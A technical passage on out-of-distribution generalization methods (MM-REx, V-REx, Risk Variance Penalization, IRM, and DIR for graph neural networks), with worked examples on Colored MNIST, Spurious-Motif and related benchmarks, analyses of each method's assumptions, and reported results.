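The two sides are equal because an average can't exceed the largest value in it. Group DRO therefore guards against new proportions of familiar environments, but not against differences larger than those seen in training. In Colored MNIST, for example, if error rates serve as losses, the colour rule has losses of 0.1 and 0.2 in the two training environments, and the shape rule has 0.25 in both. Group DRO prefers the colour rule because its worst loss is lower.

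Minimax risk extrapolation (MM-REx) allows negative weights, down to a limit $q_{\min}$ that the user sets:

$$\max_{q_e\ge q_{\min},\ \sum_e q_e=1}\ \sum_e q_e R^e(f)=(1-m\,q_{\min})\max_e R^e(f)+q_{\min}\sum_e R^e(f).$$

The maximum gives weight $q_{\min}$ to every environment except the worst one, which gets the remaining weight. With $q_{\min}=-7$, the colour rule's loss becomes $8\times0.2-7\times0.1=0.9$, which equals its error rate in the test environment. The two match because the environments of Colored MNIST differ only in the rate of mismatched colours, so applying the same weights to the two training distributions produces the test distribution. The shape rule's loss stays at 0.25 for any weights, so it has the lower MM-REx loss once $q_{\min}$ is below −0.5.

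Extrapolation can also go too far, since a $q_{\min}$ below −8 here would require a mismatch rate above 100%. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that extrapolated mixtures can give some examples negative probabilities, and so may not correspond to any possible data. As $q_{\min}$ falls towards minus infinity, the penalty for any difference between the losses grows without bound, and only models with equal losses remain acceptable.

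### The variance penalty

V-REx adds the variance of the losses to their sum, with a penalty weight $\beta$:

$$\min_f\ \sum_e R^e(f)+\beta\,\mathrm{Var}\big(R^1(f),\dots,R^m(f)\big).$$

Setting $\beta=0$ gives ERM when the environments are equally large. For two environments, doubling the MM-REx objective doesn't change its solution and gives $R^1+R^2+(1-2q_{\min})\,|R^1-R^2|$. V-REx replaces the absolute difference with a squared one, since the variance of two losses is $(R^1-R^2)^2/4$.

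Squaring makes the objective easier to train. The gradient of the V-REx objective is

$$\sum_e\Big[1+\frac{2\beta}{m}\big(R^e-\bar R\big)\Big]\nabla R^e,$$

where $\bar R$ is the average loss. An environment whose loss is far enough below average gets a negative weight, so training deliberately makes the model worse there, as in MM-REx. But under V-REx the weights return smoothly to 1 as the losses become equal, whereas under MM-REx they jump whenever a different environment becomes the worst. Krueger and colleagues found V-REx simpler, more stable and more effective, and suspect that the smoother gradient is the reason. The penalty is also cheap, because it needs only the losses, while training with IRMv1 means differentiating a gradient.

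For the two Colored MNIST rules, again with error rates as losses, the objective works out as follows:

| Rule | Losses | Sum | Variance | V-REx objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.10, 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.0025 | $0.30+0.0025\beta$ |
| Shape | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |

Relying on shape gives a lower V-REx objective only when $\beta$ exceeds 80. Some versions average the losses instead of summing them, which would lower the threshold to 40, so penalty weights from different papers aren't directly comparable.

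A model could also apply the colour rule to a random share $t$ of the images and the shape rule to the rest. Its objective is $0.5-0.2t+0.0025\beta t^2$, which is lowest at $t=40/\beta$ when $\beta$ is above 40. The best such model uses colour for half the images at $\beta=80$ and for 0.4% of them at $\beta=10{,}000$. As with IRMv1, a larger penalty weight reduces reliance on the spurious feature but does not fully remove it.

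For their experiment with real networks, Krueger and colleagues kept the settings that Arjovsky and colleagues had used for IRM and replaced only the penalty:

| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| Group DRO | 88.9% | 22.3% ± 4.6 |
| MM-REx | 72.4% | 66.1% ± 1.5 |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% ± 2.5 |
| V-REx | 71.5% | 68.7% ± 0.9 |

V-REx gains 51.6 points over ERM, and the differences among the three invariance methods are small compared with their uncertainty. Krueger and colleagues note that some of these results depend on tuning with the test set. In a separate run, they found that $\beta=100$ gave the lowest worst-case training loss, so that model would have been the best by group DRO's criterion. Heavier penalties made the losses more equal across environments and the model more consistent across colour correlations, but they also raised the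 training loss.

### Equal loss and equal optimal classifiers

Krueger and colleagues prove that equal losses can reveal the causes of $Y$ in linear models if the inputs include all of those causes, the environments change only the inputs, and the noise in $Y$ is the same everywhere. Environments that fix each input at three different values are enough. If a model has the wrong coefficient on an input, its loss is a quadratic function of the value at which that input is fixed. At most two values can then give the same loss as the undisturbed data, so at least one of the three gives a different loss.

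The example in which $X_1$ causes $Y$ and $Y$ causes $X_2$ breaks that last condition. The correct predictor, $X_1$, satisfies IRM's constraint, but its loss is 1 in the quiet environment and 4 in the noisy one, because $Y$ is harder to predict there. V-REx penalises this predictor because the variance of its losses is 2.25.

V-REx in fact favours the wrong input. If $\sigma_1^2$, $\sigma_Y^2$ and $\sigma_2^2$ are the variances of $X_1$, of the noise in $Y$ and of the noise in $X_2$, the predictor $c_1X_1+c_2X_2$ has the loss

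$$\sigma_1^2(c_1+c_2-1)^2+\sigma_Y^2(c_2-1)^2+\sigma_2^2c_2^2.$$

In the example, $\sigma_1^2$ and $\sigma_Y^2$ both rise from 1 to 4. The loss stays the same only if both variances have multipliers of zero, which requires $c_2=1$ and $c_1=0$. The predictor is then $X_2$ alone, with a loss of 1 in both environments. Its V-REx objective is 2, compared with $5+2.25\beta$ for the cause, $X_1$, so $X_2$ has the lower objective at every penalty weight $\beta$. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reaches the same conclusion for environments where both variances change.

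When only the noise in $X_2$ changes, its multiplier $c_2^2$ must be zero, so V-REx correctly uses only $X_1$. *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (2022) finds that IRM can recover the causal predictor whichever of the three variances changes, while V-REx can't when the noise in $Y$ changes.

Experiments on ten-dimensional versions of this problem gave similar results. When the noise in the effects of $Y$ varied, Krueger and colleagues measured a mean squared error in the estimated coefficients of at most 0.008 for both IRM and V-REx. When the noise in $Y$ varied, the error for the non-causal variables in one of the tasks was 0.10 for IRM and 19.15 for V-REx. To allow for harder environments, they tried subtracting the variance of $Y$ in each environment from the loss, but this didn't solve the problem and worsened the results on the easier tasks. The three-variable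 example suggests why. The variance of $Y$ is 2 in the quiet environment and 8 in the noisy one, so the adjusted losses of $X_1$ are −1 and −4, which are no closer together than before. A correct adjustment would subtract only the unpredictable part of the variance, which nobody knows in advance.

Rosenfeld and colleagues point out that V-REx needs both the average and the variance of $Y$ given the features to be the same in every environment, while IRM needs only the average to be the same. Even when this stronger condition holds, V-REx can fail if there are too few environments. In their model, if there are no more environments than spurious dimensions and the spurious noise is constant, some predictor that uses spurious features does better on the V-REx objective than the best invariant predictor, at every penalty weight $\beta$. This predictor has equal losses in all training environments,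 so its penalty is zero.

Requiring equal loss helps in the two-bit problem where IRMv1 accepts a predictor that relies on colour more than ERM does. That predictor has training losses of 0.15 and 0.17, so V-REx penalises it. Among predictors with equal losses, the one with the lowest loss outputs ±0.80 based on shape alone, which is the solution of the full IRM problem. A predictor can satisfy either the IRMv1 condition or the equal-loss condition without satisfying the other. *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* (2022) combines the two and studies which predictors satisfy both in this problem.

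### The claimed advantage under covariate shift

Under pure covariate shift, IRM has nothing to remove, but V-REx can still change the model by making it use more of its limited capacity on environments with high loss. Krueger and colleagues give an example, shown here with made-up losses, in which a model must label inputs as A or B with no information about which is which. Calling an A a B gives a loss of 4, and calling a B an A gives a loss of 1. If the training environments contain 80% and 90% As, ERM and group DRO both produce a model that always answers A, with losses of 0.2 and 0.1. Its loss would be 1 in an environment with only Bs. Only a model that answers B 20% of the time has equal losses, which are 0.8 for any mix of As and Bs. Its worst case is better, but it does far worse on the training environments, so it is preferable only if the mix could change that much.

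Krueger and colleagues tested the claim on images by adding covariate shift to Colored MNIST in three ways. They varied the share of digits from 0 to 4, the share of the digits 1, 2, 6 and 7, or the share of one of two shades of each colour. As in the original, the link between colour and label still differed between the training environments. V-REx was more accurate than IRM in all three.

They then drew 340 random settings for each level of shift, to check whether IRM had merely been badly tuned. Under strong shift, no setting brought IRM above the 50% accuracy of guessing. V-REx did better than guessing in 4.4% of trials with unbalanced classes, 23.7% with unbalanced digits and 2.0% with unbalanced shades. This supports the claimed advantage, but a user who picked a setting at random would usually have failed with V-REx too. V-REx succeeded less often under milder shift than elsewhere,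 because it more often learned a degenerate rule such as predicting the opposite of what the colour indicates.

An independent test comes from engineering. Yuan, Park and Lejeune (2022), in *Towards Out of Distribution Generalization for Problems in Mechanics*, turned images of digits and letters into simulated blocks of material, with a stiff character in a soft background. The task was to predict how much energy a block stores when stretched. The character was 100 and 90 times as stiff as the background in training, and 75 and 50 times as stiff in the two test sets. They tuned the penalties only on data from the training environments, and used two backbones: a fully connected network (MLP) and LeNet, a small convolutional network. The table gives the root mean squared error on the two test sets, after averaging the predictions of 15 networks:

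| Data and backbone | ERM | IRM | V-REx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, MLP | 55.5 / 92.5 | 39.9 / 44.2 | 43.1 / 53.4 |
| Digits, LeNet | 22.5 / 35.8 | 11.7 / 18.2 | 8.8 / 7.9 |
| Letters, MLP | 87.2 / 167.6 | 72.4 / 136.2 | 58.9 / 111.2 |
| Letters, LeNet | 80.8 / 162.5 | 52.8 / 106.1 | 42.6 / 77.9 |

V-REx beats IRM in three of the four rows, but on digits, which method does better depends on the backbone. ERM with LeNet has a lower error on digits than either invariance method with the MLP. IRM beats ERM in all four rows, even though the theory doesn't predict that it should help under covariate shift, so the penalties may help for some reason other than finding invariant features.

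Yuan and colleagues also built datasets with a spurious correlation by selecting samples in which a block's total stiffness tracked its stored energy. A small second training environment had the opposite relation. With the MLP, V-REx lowered the error on the first test set relative to ERM, from 29.5 to 25.9 for digits and from 36.5 to 27.7 for letters. With LeNet, V-REx raised the error slightly, from 11.0 to 11.2 for digits and from 21.8 to 22.5 for letters. Replacing the MLP with LeNet under ERM reduced the error more than adding V-REx to the MLP did.

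### Other benchmarks and the timing of the penalty

Krueger and colleagues also ran V-REx on four datasets from DomainBed, a suite for comparing such methods under common rules. They chose settings using held-out data from the training environments, and took the ERM and IRM results from the suite's creators:

| Method | Colored MNIST | VLCS | PACS | OfficeHome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 52.0% | 77.4% | 85.7% | 67.5% |
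| IRM | 51.8% | 78.1% | 84.4% | 66.6% |
| V-REx | 52.1% | 77.9% | 85.8% | 66.7% |

The lead over ERM on Colored MNIST is 0.1 points here. In another experiment, models predicted from financial indicators whether companies would gain value in the following year. Accuracy averaged over 20 combinations of years was 54.6% for ERM, 55.3% for IRM and 55.5% for V-REx, with no significant difference.

V-REx did better in simulated robot control. The robot received noisy readings of its state, plus clean copies of one or two of them. The copies were more informative, but their scale was unreliable because they were multiplied by 1 and 2 in the training environments and by 3 in the test. After tuning on a third task, V-REx outperformed both IRM and ERM on the two reported tasks, averaged over ten runs.

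Both penalties were sensitive to when they took effect. On Colored MNIST, Krueger and colleagues got the best results by raising the penalty weight sharply after about 100 passes through the data. If the weight is raised too early, the penalty pushes the network towards a constant output before it has learned any useful features. A network that has memorised its training data has a loss near zero in every environment, so raising the weight too late has little effect. For the same reason, ERM alone eventually brought both penalties close to zero. Krueger and colleagues suggest raising the weight when overfitting begins, which a user can detect without test data, but they formed this idea on Colored MNIST and hadn't tested it elsewhere.

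*From Objectives to What Models Learn* (2026) derives each penalty for the early phase, when a model has only a small weight on a feature. If the environments start with equal losses, the leading V-REx term depends on how much the feature's link to the label varies between environments. The corresponding IRMv1 term depends on the average squared strength of that link, so IRMv1 initially penalises reliance on even a perfectly stable feature. If the starting losses differ, V-REx has another term that can favour a feature that is more predictive in the harder environments, whether or not it is stable. In the three-variable example, $X_2$ is such a feature.

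### Risk Variance Penalization

The step from MM-REx to V-REx replaced one penalty with another without showing what worst case the new one guards against. Xie, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Variance Penalization*, close this gap by replacing the variance with its square root, the standard deviation. Their objective (RVP) is

$$\bar R(f)+\lambda\,\mathrm{SD}\big(R^1(f),\dots,R^n(f)\big),$$

where $\bar R$ is the average loss over the $n$ training environments.

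This is again a worst case over mixtures with negative weights. MM-REx limits how negative each weight can be, while RVP limits the total squared distance of the weights from equal shares. Under that limit, the weighted loss is largest when the weights move away from equal shares in proportion to how far each loss is from the average. The loss then increases by exactly a multiple of the standard deviation, and $\lambda$ sets how far the weights can move. Xie and colleagues show that, for a given model and dataset, some $\lambda$ makes the two objectives equal. With two environments, RVP and MM-REx are the same method, with $\lambda=1-2q_{\min}$.

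For the Colored MNIST rules, the RVP objective is $0.15+0.05\lambda$ for colour and 0.25 for shape, so shape has the lower objective when $\lambda$ exceeds 2. Above that threshold, the best mix of the two rules under RVP doesn't use colour at all, whereas the best mix under V-REx always includes a small share of it. However, the gradient of RVP's penalty doesn't fade as the losses approach each other, so RVP lacks the smoothness that Krueger and colleagues credit for V-REx's stability.

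Xie and colleagues also derive a rule for choosing the penalty weight. They treat the training environments as a random sample from a larger population of environments. The RVP objective then acts as an upper confidence limit on a model's average loss in that population. For a confidence level of $1-\gamma$,

$$\lambda=\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\gamma)}{\sqrt n},$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the quantile function of the standard normal distribution. At 97.5% confidence with three environments, $\lambda=1.96/\sqrt3\approx1.13$. The rule needs no test data, which is a real advantage over the searches described above. But it relies on a large-sample approximation with only a handful of environments, and it assumes a model fixed in advance rather than one chosen by minimising the objective.

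The rule also protects against shifts milder than a reversed correlation. With the two training environments of Colored MNIST, it gives $\lambda\approx1.39$, which is below the threshold of 2, so RVP would choose colour. That choice is reasonable if future environments resemble the training ones, but it fails badly in the actual test, where the colour correlation is reversed. Xie and colleagues associate invariance with large penalty weights.

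On PACS, they tested the rule by training on three of the four environments and recording the lowest accuracy across all four. RVP with $\lambda=1.13$ beat ERM by 0.3 to 1.4 points, depending on which environment was left out, and the standard deviations across runs were about 0.6 to 2.4 points. On VLCS, RVP was slightly better than ERM for three of the left-out environments and slightly worse for the fourth. Raising the penalty weight from 1 to 100 lowered accuracy by far more than any of these gains. With art paintings left out of PACS, IRM's accuracy fell from 87.3% to 72.6%, V-REx's from 87.2% to 84.2% and RVP's from 87.7% to 84.4%. All of these figures use the best accuracy each run reached at any point in training, judged on the test data, so they show what the methods can achieve rather than the accuracy a user would get.

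Xie and colleagues also tested equality by itself on Colored MNIST, by training networks to reach the same prescribed loss in both training environments without rewarding them for making that loss low. The networks ignored shape. They followed colour at one stage of training and predicted the opposite of what colour indicated at another.

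## DIR: a subgraph whose prediction survives swapping the rest

IRM and V-REx require labels that identify the environment each training example came from. Graph datasets rarely include these labels, because assigning them takes expert knowledge, for example to decide which molecules belong together. Splitting the data at random doesn't help, because random groups share one distribution. Any difference in loss between them is sampling noise and doesn't show which features are spurious.

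*Discovering Invariant Rationales for Graph Neural Networks* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduces DIR, a method that creates environments from a single training set without environment labels. DIR splits each graph into a rationale, the part the model uses for its prediction, and a remainder. During training, it pairs each rationale with the remainders of other graphs and penalises predictions whose loss depends on the pairing.

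### The causal model and the objective

Wu and colleagues illustrate the problem with Spurious-Motif, a synthetic benchmark. Each graph joins a small motif (a cycle, a house or a crane) to a base (a tree, a ladder or a wheel), and the label is the type of motif. If 90% of the houses in the training data are joined to trees, a network can score well by recognising trees.

In their causal model, a graph $G$ consists of two disjoint parts, the causal part $C$ and the remainder $S$. Only $C$ determines the label $Y$, apart from noise. $C$ and $S$ may be independent, $C$ may influence $S$, or a common cause may influence both. A link between $C$ and $S$ can make $S$ predict the label, but once $C$ is known, $S$ adds nothing:

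$$Y \perp S \mid C.$$

An intervention, written $do(S=s)$, sets the remainder to a particular $s$ and cuts its ties to whatever normally influences it. If $R^s(h)$ is the loss of a model $h$ under that intervention, the DIR objective is

$$\min_h\ \mathbb{E}_s\big[R^s(h)\big]+\lambda\,\mathrm{Var}_s\big(R^s(h)\big).$$

This is V-REx with one environment for each remainder. V-REx sums the losses, whereas DIR averages them, so with $m$ environments a V-REx penalty weight of $\beta$ corresponds to $\lambda=\beta/m$. With collected environments, V-REx can reject the correct predictor when the noise in $Y$ differs between them. DIR's manufactured environments avoid this problem because they all contain the same rationales with the same labels, and therefore the same noise. But they all come from one pooled dataset, and recombining its pieces adds no new evidence about which piece is causal.

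### The algorithm

Wu and colleagues implement the objective with two GNNs and two classifiers:

1. **Score the edges.** The first GNN, the rationale generator, computes a vector $z_i$ for every node. The edge between nodes $i$ and $j$ gets the score $\sigma(z_i^\top z_j)$, where the sigmoid function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.
2. **Split the graph.** The edges with the highest scores, a share $r$ of the total, form the rationale $\tilde c$. The other edges form the remainder $\tilde s$. With $r=0.25$, a graph of 36 edges has a rationale of 9.
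3. **Swap the remainders.** The algorithm stores the remainders in a memory bank and pairs each rationale with remainders from the bank. In the published pseudocode, the bank is the current batch, so $B$ graphs give $B^2$ pairs in $B$ environments.
4. **Classify both parts.** A second GNN, the encoder, turns each rationale and each remainder into one vector. A causal classifier computes logits $\hat y_{\tilde c}$ from the rationale, and a shortcut classifier computes logits $\hat y_{\tilde s}$ from the remainder. Logits are class scores before conversion to probabilities.
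5. **Combine the outputs.** The joint prediction multiplies the two class by class: $\hat y=\hat y_{\tilde c}\odot\sigma(\hat y_{\tilde s})$.
6. **Update the networks.** The DIR objective compares each joint prediction with the label of the graph that supplied the rationale. It trains the generator, the encoder and the causal classifier. A separate loss trains the shortcut classifier to predict a remainder's original label.

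At test time the model uses $\hat y_{\tilde c}$ alone.

The algorithm blocks gradients from the DIR objective to the shortcut classifier, so training can't lower the joint loss by changing the correction instead of improving the rationale. It also blocks gradients from the shortcut loss to the encoder and the generator, which would otherwise learn to extract spurious features.

The product in step 5 corrects for the shortcut. When a house is paired with a tree, the shortcut classifier favours "house", so the product leaves the logit for "house" large and the loss small, and the main networks learn little. When a house is paired with a wheel, the product shrinks the logit for "house" and the loss rises, which pushes the main networks during training to use stronger evidence in the rationale. This assumes that the logit for the correct class is positive, since multiplying a negative logit by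 a larger factor lowers it.

Without the product, swapping remainders would have no effect. The causal classifier takes only the rationale as input, so its loss would be the same with any remainder, and the variance would be zero for every split. An intervention therefore affects the loss only through the shortcut classifier's output, which is one number per class. That output does vary in trained models. On Spurious-Motif with 90% of the bases matching the motif, Wu and colleagues measured an average entropy of 0.53 for the shortcut predictions, compared with 1.10 for a uniform guess among three classes.

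To isolate the effect of the variance penalty, Wu and colleagues also trained DIR-Var, which differs from DIR only in setting $\lambda=0$. The difference in results between DIR-Var and ERM is harder to interpret. They attribute it to the swaps, which they regard as data augmentation, but DIR-Var also has a rationale generator that the ERM model lacks. DIR therefore differs from ERM in both architecture and objective, whereas IRM and V-REx leave the network unchanged.

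### A batch of three graphs

Suppose a batch contains a house on a tree, a cycle on a ladder and a house on a wheel, and the generator has found the motif in each. In the full training set, trees are usually paired with houses, ladders with cycles and wheels with cranes, so the third graph is an exception. The causal classifier gives the correct motif a logit of 4 and the other two 0. The shortcut classifier gives each base's usual motif a logit of 2 and the others −2, which the sigmoid turns into multipliers of 0.88 and 0.12.

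A house paired with a tree has a joint logit of $4\times0.88=3.52$ for "house" and a cross-entropy loss of 0.06. The same house paired with a ladder has a logit of only 0.48 and a loss of 0.81. All nine pairs give:

| Remainder | House (graph 1) | Cycle (graph 2) | House (graph 3) | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | 0.06 | 0.81 | 0.06 | 0.31 |
| Ladder | 0.81 | 0.06 | 0.81 | 0.56 |
| Wheel | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

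The average over the three environments is 0.557 and the variance is 0.042. At $\lambda=0.01$, the value Wu and colleagues used for Spurious-Motif, the penalty adds only 0.0004 to the objective.

Now suppose the generator has the split backwards, so that the bases are the rationales and the motifs are the remainders. With classifiers of the same strength, the causal classifier labels the wheel "crane" and is wrong about graph 3. The average loss rises to 0.716, but it's the same for all three remainders, so the variance is zero. The correct split has the lower objective only because its average loss is lower. The penalty favours the wrong split, which would have the lower objective if $\lambda$ were above about 3.8.

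These outputs are invented and held fixed, whereas training would adjust them, so the example doesn't show that the penalty is harmful in practice. It does show why the algorithm needs graphs that break the usual pairing, like graph 3, to identify the causal part. If the batch had held a crane on the wheel in place of graph 3, every base would have matched its motif, and the two splits would have had the same average loss and variance.

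### What the theorems assume

Wu and colleagues prove two main results about the prediction from $C$ alone. First, the true function from $C$ to $Y$ minimises the average loss under interventions and has the same loss under each of them, so the variance of its loss is zero. Second, if exactly one non-trivial causal part exists and the loss function is strict, no other function satisfies both conditions. The algorithm instead trains on the joint prediction, whose loss varies with the remainder even when the split is perfect, as the table above shows.

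The results also need several assumptions about the data, and each of them can fail.

**$C$ and $S$ are separable.** Wu and colleagues describe graphs that violate this assumption and place them outside the scope of their method. Each graph contains several motifs of one type, and the label is that type. The spurious feature is how the motifs are connected, such as in a line or a ring. If houses usually form rings, a model can recognise the ring instead of the houses. But the ring runs through the houses, so moving only the connecting edges to another graph wouldn't transfer its shape. Cutting the ring into two lines breaks the spurious pattern but can lose part of the causal feature.

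**No piece of the remainder could pass for the causal part.** They consider this natural for images, because a piece of a landscape is still landscape. The assumption is less safe for graphs, and it is doubtful even for Spurious-Motif. A house is a square with a triangle on top and has five nodes and six edges. A wheel is a ring of nodes all joined to a hub. The hub and four consecutive ring nodes contain all six edges of a house. So in a graph labelled "cycle", a rationale taken from a wheel can look exactly like a house.

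**$C$ is unique.** One film review that Wu and colleagues use as an example praises "a majestic achievement, an epic of astonishing grandeur". Either half is enough to show that the review is positive, so it has at least two sufficient rationales. Wu and colleagues would prefer the smallest one, but finding it takes a search whose running time can grow exponentially with the size of the graph.

**DIR assumes the rationale's size is known.** To avoid that search, it fixes the share $r$ of edges to keep in advance: 0.25 for Spurious-Motif, 0.6 for the film reviews, and 0.8 for the molecules and for the digit images converted to graphs. At 0.8, the model can discard only a fifth of the edges. A fixed share also keeps too many edges when the test graphs are larger than the training graphs. Spurious-Motif graphs average 35 edges in training and 131 in the test, because the test set includes larger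 bases. A quarter of the edges is about 9 in training and 33 in the test. A house has six edges in both, so at least 27 of the 33 must come from the base, however good the generator is.

**$S$ does not cause $C$.** Suppose label noise gives even the best predictor an error rate of 10% on houses and 30% on cycles. If ladders lead to houses 80% of the time and trees lead to houses 20% of the time, the predictor's error rate is 14% when the base is fixed as a ladder and 26% when it is fixed as a tree. The penalty then counts against the correct predictor because its losses are unequal. This matters more for the theorem than for the algorithm, which pairs every remainder with the same set of rationales, so the base never influences the mix of motifs.

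The memory bank holds only remainders from the training data, so a star-shaped base that first appears in the test data could still mislead the generator. Wu and colleagues suggest adding known patterns to the bank from outside sources, or searching a test graph for rationales found in training.

### Two ways for a remainder to become spurious

The assumption $Y\perp S\mid C$ also restricts how the spurious correlation can arise. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Causally Invariant Representations for Out-of-Distribution Generalization on Graphs*, distinguish two causal structures. With fully informative invariant features (FIIF), the remainder depends on $C$ and the environment $E$. With partially informative invariant features (PIIF), it depends on the label and the environment:

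$$\text{FIIF: } S=f(C,E)\qquad\qquad \text{PIIF: } S=f(Y,E).$$

Spurious-Motif has the FIIF structure, because the type of motif determines which base is likely. Colored MNIST has the PIIF structure, because colour depends on the label after the random flips and therefore gives information about those flips that shape can't.

*Learning Invariant Graph Representations Through Redundant Information* (Halder, Dissanayake and Dutta, 2025) gives a small numerical example of both FIIF and PIIF. In the FIIF example, $Y=C$ and $S$ is $C$ plus noise, so $S$ contains no information about $Y$ that $C$ lacks. The PIIF example has the same form as the regression example used for IRM, with $C$ as $X_1$ and $S$ as $X_2$. If the noise in $Y$ is much larger than the noise in $S$, the spurious variable $S$ contains more information about the label $Y$ than the causal variable $C$ does.

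Under FIIF, everything $S$ reveals about the label comes through $C$, so with unlimited pooled data $C$ predicts the label at least as well as $S$. A network may still rely on $S$ because $S$ is easier to learn or because the data are limited, and both effects depend on the network. Under PIIF, $S$ can predict the label better than $C$, and then minimising the average loss over the pooled data makes the network rely on $S$, however good the network is.

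Chen, Zhang and colleagues use this distinction to classify existing methods and their own, CIGA. Roughly, CIGA compares graphs with the same label and selects the subgraphs that have most in common. GIB, also in the table, searches for a subgraph that is informative about the label but retains little other information about the graph.

| Method | Needs environment labels | Structures covered | OOD guarantee |
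|---|---|---|---|
| IRM | Yes | PIIF | Yes |
| IRM with an information bottleneck | Yes | FIIF and PIIF | Yes |
| GIB | No | FIIF | Yes |
| DIR | No | FIIF | No |
| CIGA | No | FIIF and PIIF | Yes |

DIR is the only method of the five without a guarantee, even for the structure it was designed for. Chen, Zhang and colleagues argue that its theorems depend on the quality of the rationale generator, which can pick up spurious correlations. The proofs support this objection because they compare different functions of the true causal part, and so assume that the generator has found it.

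CIGA's inventors made the table, and later papers dispute parts of it. CIGA's guarantee assumes that, given the label, the causal part is at least as predictable as the spurious part. That excludes cases like Colored MNIST, where colour follows the label more closely than shape does. Halder and colleagues object that one of CIGA's two versions rewards the remainder for containing information about the label. Under FIIF, the true remainder has no such information of its own, so the reward can lead the model to put causal material in the remainder.

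### When the generator picks the wrong part

Chen, Bian and colleagues (2023), in *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?*, work out what the swaps do when the generator has the split backwards. They use a graph version of Colored MNIST, with the motif in place of shape and the base in place of colour. DIR sees only the pooled data. Each swapped graph keeps the label that came with its supposed rationale, so the share of matches changes as follows:

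| Data | Motif matches label | Base matches label |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled training data | 75% | 85% |
| After swaps, correct split | 75% | 50% |
| After swaps, reversed split | 50% | 85% |

When the split is correct, the swaps leave the base no better than chance at predicting the label, as intended. But if the split is reversed, they destroy the causal relation and leave the spurious one intact. Training is also more likely to start from the reversed split here, because the base is the better predictor in the pooled data. Chen, Bian and colleagues tested this argument on GREA, which builds its environments as DIR does, and found that GREA performed about as well as ERM.

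Wu and colleagues' measurements suggest that the generator often misses the causal part even under FIIF. On Spurious-Motif, 26% of the five top-ranked edges belonged to the true motif when motifs and bases were independent in training, and 19% did when 90% of the bases matched. Other methods that select subgraphs did worse. During training on this dataset, the variance penalty first rose and then fell almost to zero, and the rationales midway through closely resembled those at the end. A generator that settles on the wrong part early may therefore have little chance to correct it later.

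Even a correct choice of edges doesn't fully separate the two parts. The version of DIR in the GOOD benchmark, adapted from Wu and colleagues' code, combines a rationale with another graph's remainder by multiplying the outputs that the two classifiers compute from separate vectors, not by building a new graph. The nodes in the rationale keep the features that the generator computed on the whole graph, after two rounds of message passing. If a single edge joins a house to its base, two rounds carry information about the base to at least three of the house's five nodes. The causal classifier can then use this information, and swapping doesn't remove it because a swap replaces only the remainder's vector.

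For some data, no generator could learn the right split without environment labels. Chen, Bian and colleagues describe a case in which the motif matches the label 80% of the time in both environments, while the base matches it 90% of the time in one and 70% in the other. With environment labels, the base is easy to reject because its match rate varies. In the pooled data, both match 80% of the time. A second problem, in which the base is stable and the motif varies, produces exactly the same pooled data, so any algorithm that is right on one problem is wrong on the other. To rule out such cases, they assume that the same part, causal or spurious, follows the label more closely in every training environment.

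## Spurious-Motif: one benchmark, several graph networks

Wu and colleagues introduced Spurious-Motif along with DIR, which beat ERM, IRM and V-REx on it at every bias level. *Interpretable and Generalizable Graph Learning via Stochastic Attention Mechanism* (Miao, Liu and Li, 2022) reports that with a different graph network, DIR's gain over ERM vanished where the bias was strongest. The paper also reports that a third network, trained with plain ERM, was more than 20 percentage points more accurate than DIR with either of the other two networks.

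### How the graphs are built

Spurious-Motif has 18,000 graphs: 9,000 for training, 3,000 for validation and 6,000 for testing. Each one joins a motif $C$ (cycle, house or crane), which alone determines the label, to a base $S$ (tree, ladder or wheel). Number the motifs and the bases from 0 to 2, so that each motif has one base with the same number. To make a training graph, Wu and colleagues pick a motif with equal probability and then pick its base with probability

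$$P(S)=b\cdot\mathbb{1}[S=C]+\frac{1-b}{2}\cdot\mathbb{1}[S\neq C].$$

If houses are paired with trees and $b=0.9$, 90% of the houses are attached to trees, 5% to ladders and 5% to wheels. At $b=1/3$, the base carries no information about the label.

The test set pairs motifs with bases at random, which removes the correlation present in training. Its bases are also much larger, so its graphs average 88.7 nodes, about three and a half times the training average of 25.4. Each node's initial features are random numbers, so a network can find the motif only from the pattern of edges.

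A rule that recognises the motif is always right in both training and the test, while a rule that looks only at the base is right with probability $b$ in training and one third of the time in the test. Unlike on Colored MNIST, the ordinary training loss therefore favours the motif, provided that the network can recognise it. If ERM does badly here, one possible reason is that the network recognises motifs poorly.

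### The original results

Wu and colleagues used a three-layer network called the Local Extremum GNN for every method and averaged the results over at least five runs. Random guessing would give 33.3% accuracy.

| Method | Balanced data | b = 0.5 | b = 0.7 | b = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 42.99% | 39.69% | 38.93% | 33.61% |
| V-REx | 42.83% | 39.43% | 39.08% | 34.81% |
| IRM | 42.26% | 41.30% | 40.16% | 35.12% |
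| DIR without the variance penalty | 45.87% | 43.81% | 42.69% | 37.12% |
| DIR | 47.03% | 45.50% | 43.36% | 39.87% |

On the three biased datasets, DIR gains 5.81, 4.43 and 6.26 points over ERM, well above the reported spread between runs. IRM gains between 1.2 and 1.6 points, and V-REx between −0.3 and 1.2, which is about the size of that spread.

The absolute accuracies are low, though. At $b=0.9$, ERM does no better than guessing, and DIR's 39.87% is what a model would get if it recognised the motif in one test graph out of ten and guessed on the rest.

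In the balanced column, there is no spurious correlation to remove, yet ERM reaches only 42.99%, 57 points short of a perfect motif detector. Raising $b$ to 0.9 lowers ERM's accuracy by another 9.4 points. So most of its errors at $b=0.9$ have some other cause, either the larger test graphs or a network that is bad at recognising motifs. The two may be connected, because the network averages its node vectors to get one vector for the graph. A house has five nodes, which is about 20% of an average training graph but only 6% of an average test graph, so its contribution to that average shrinks by more than two thirds.

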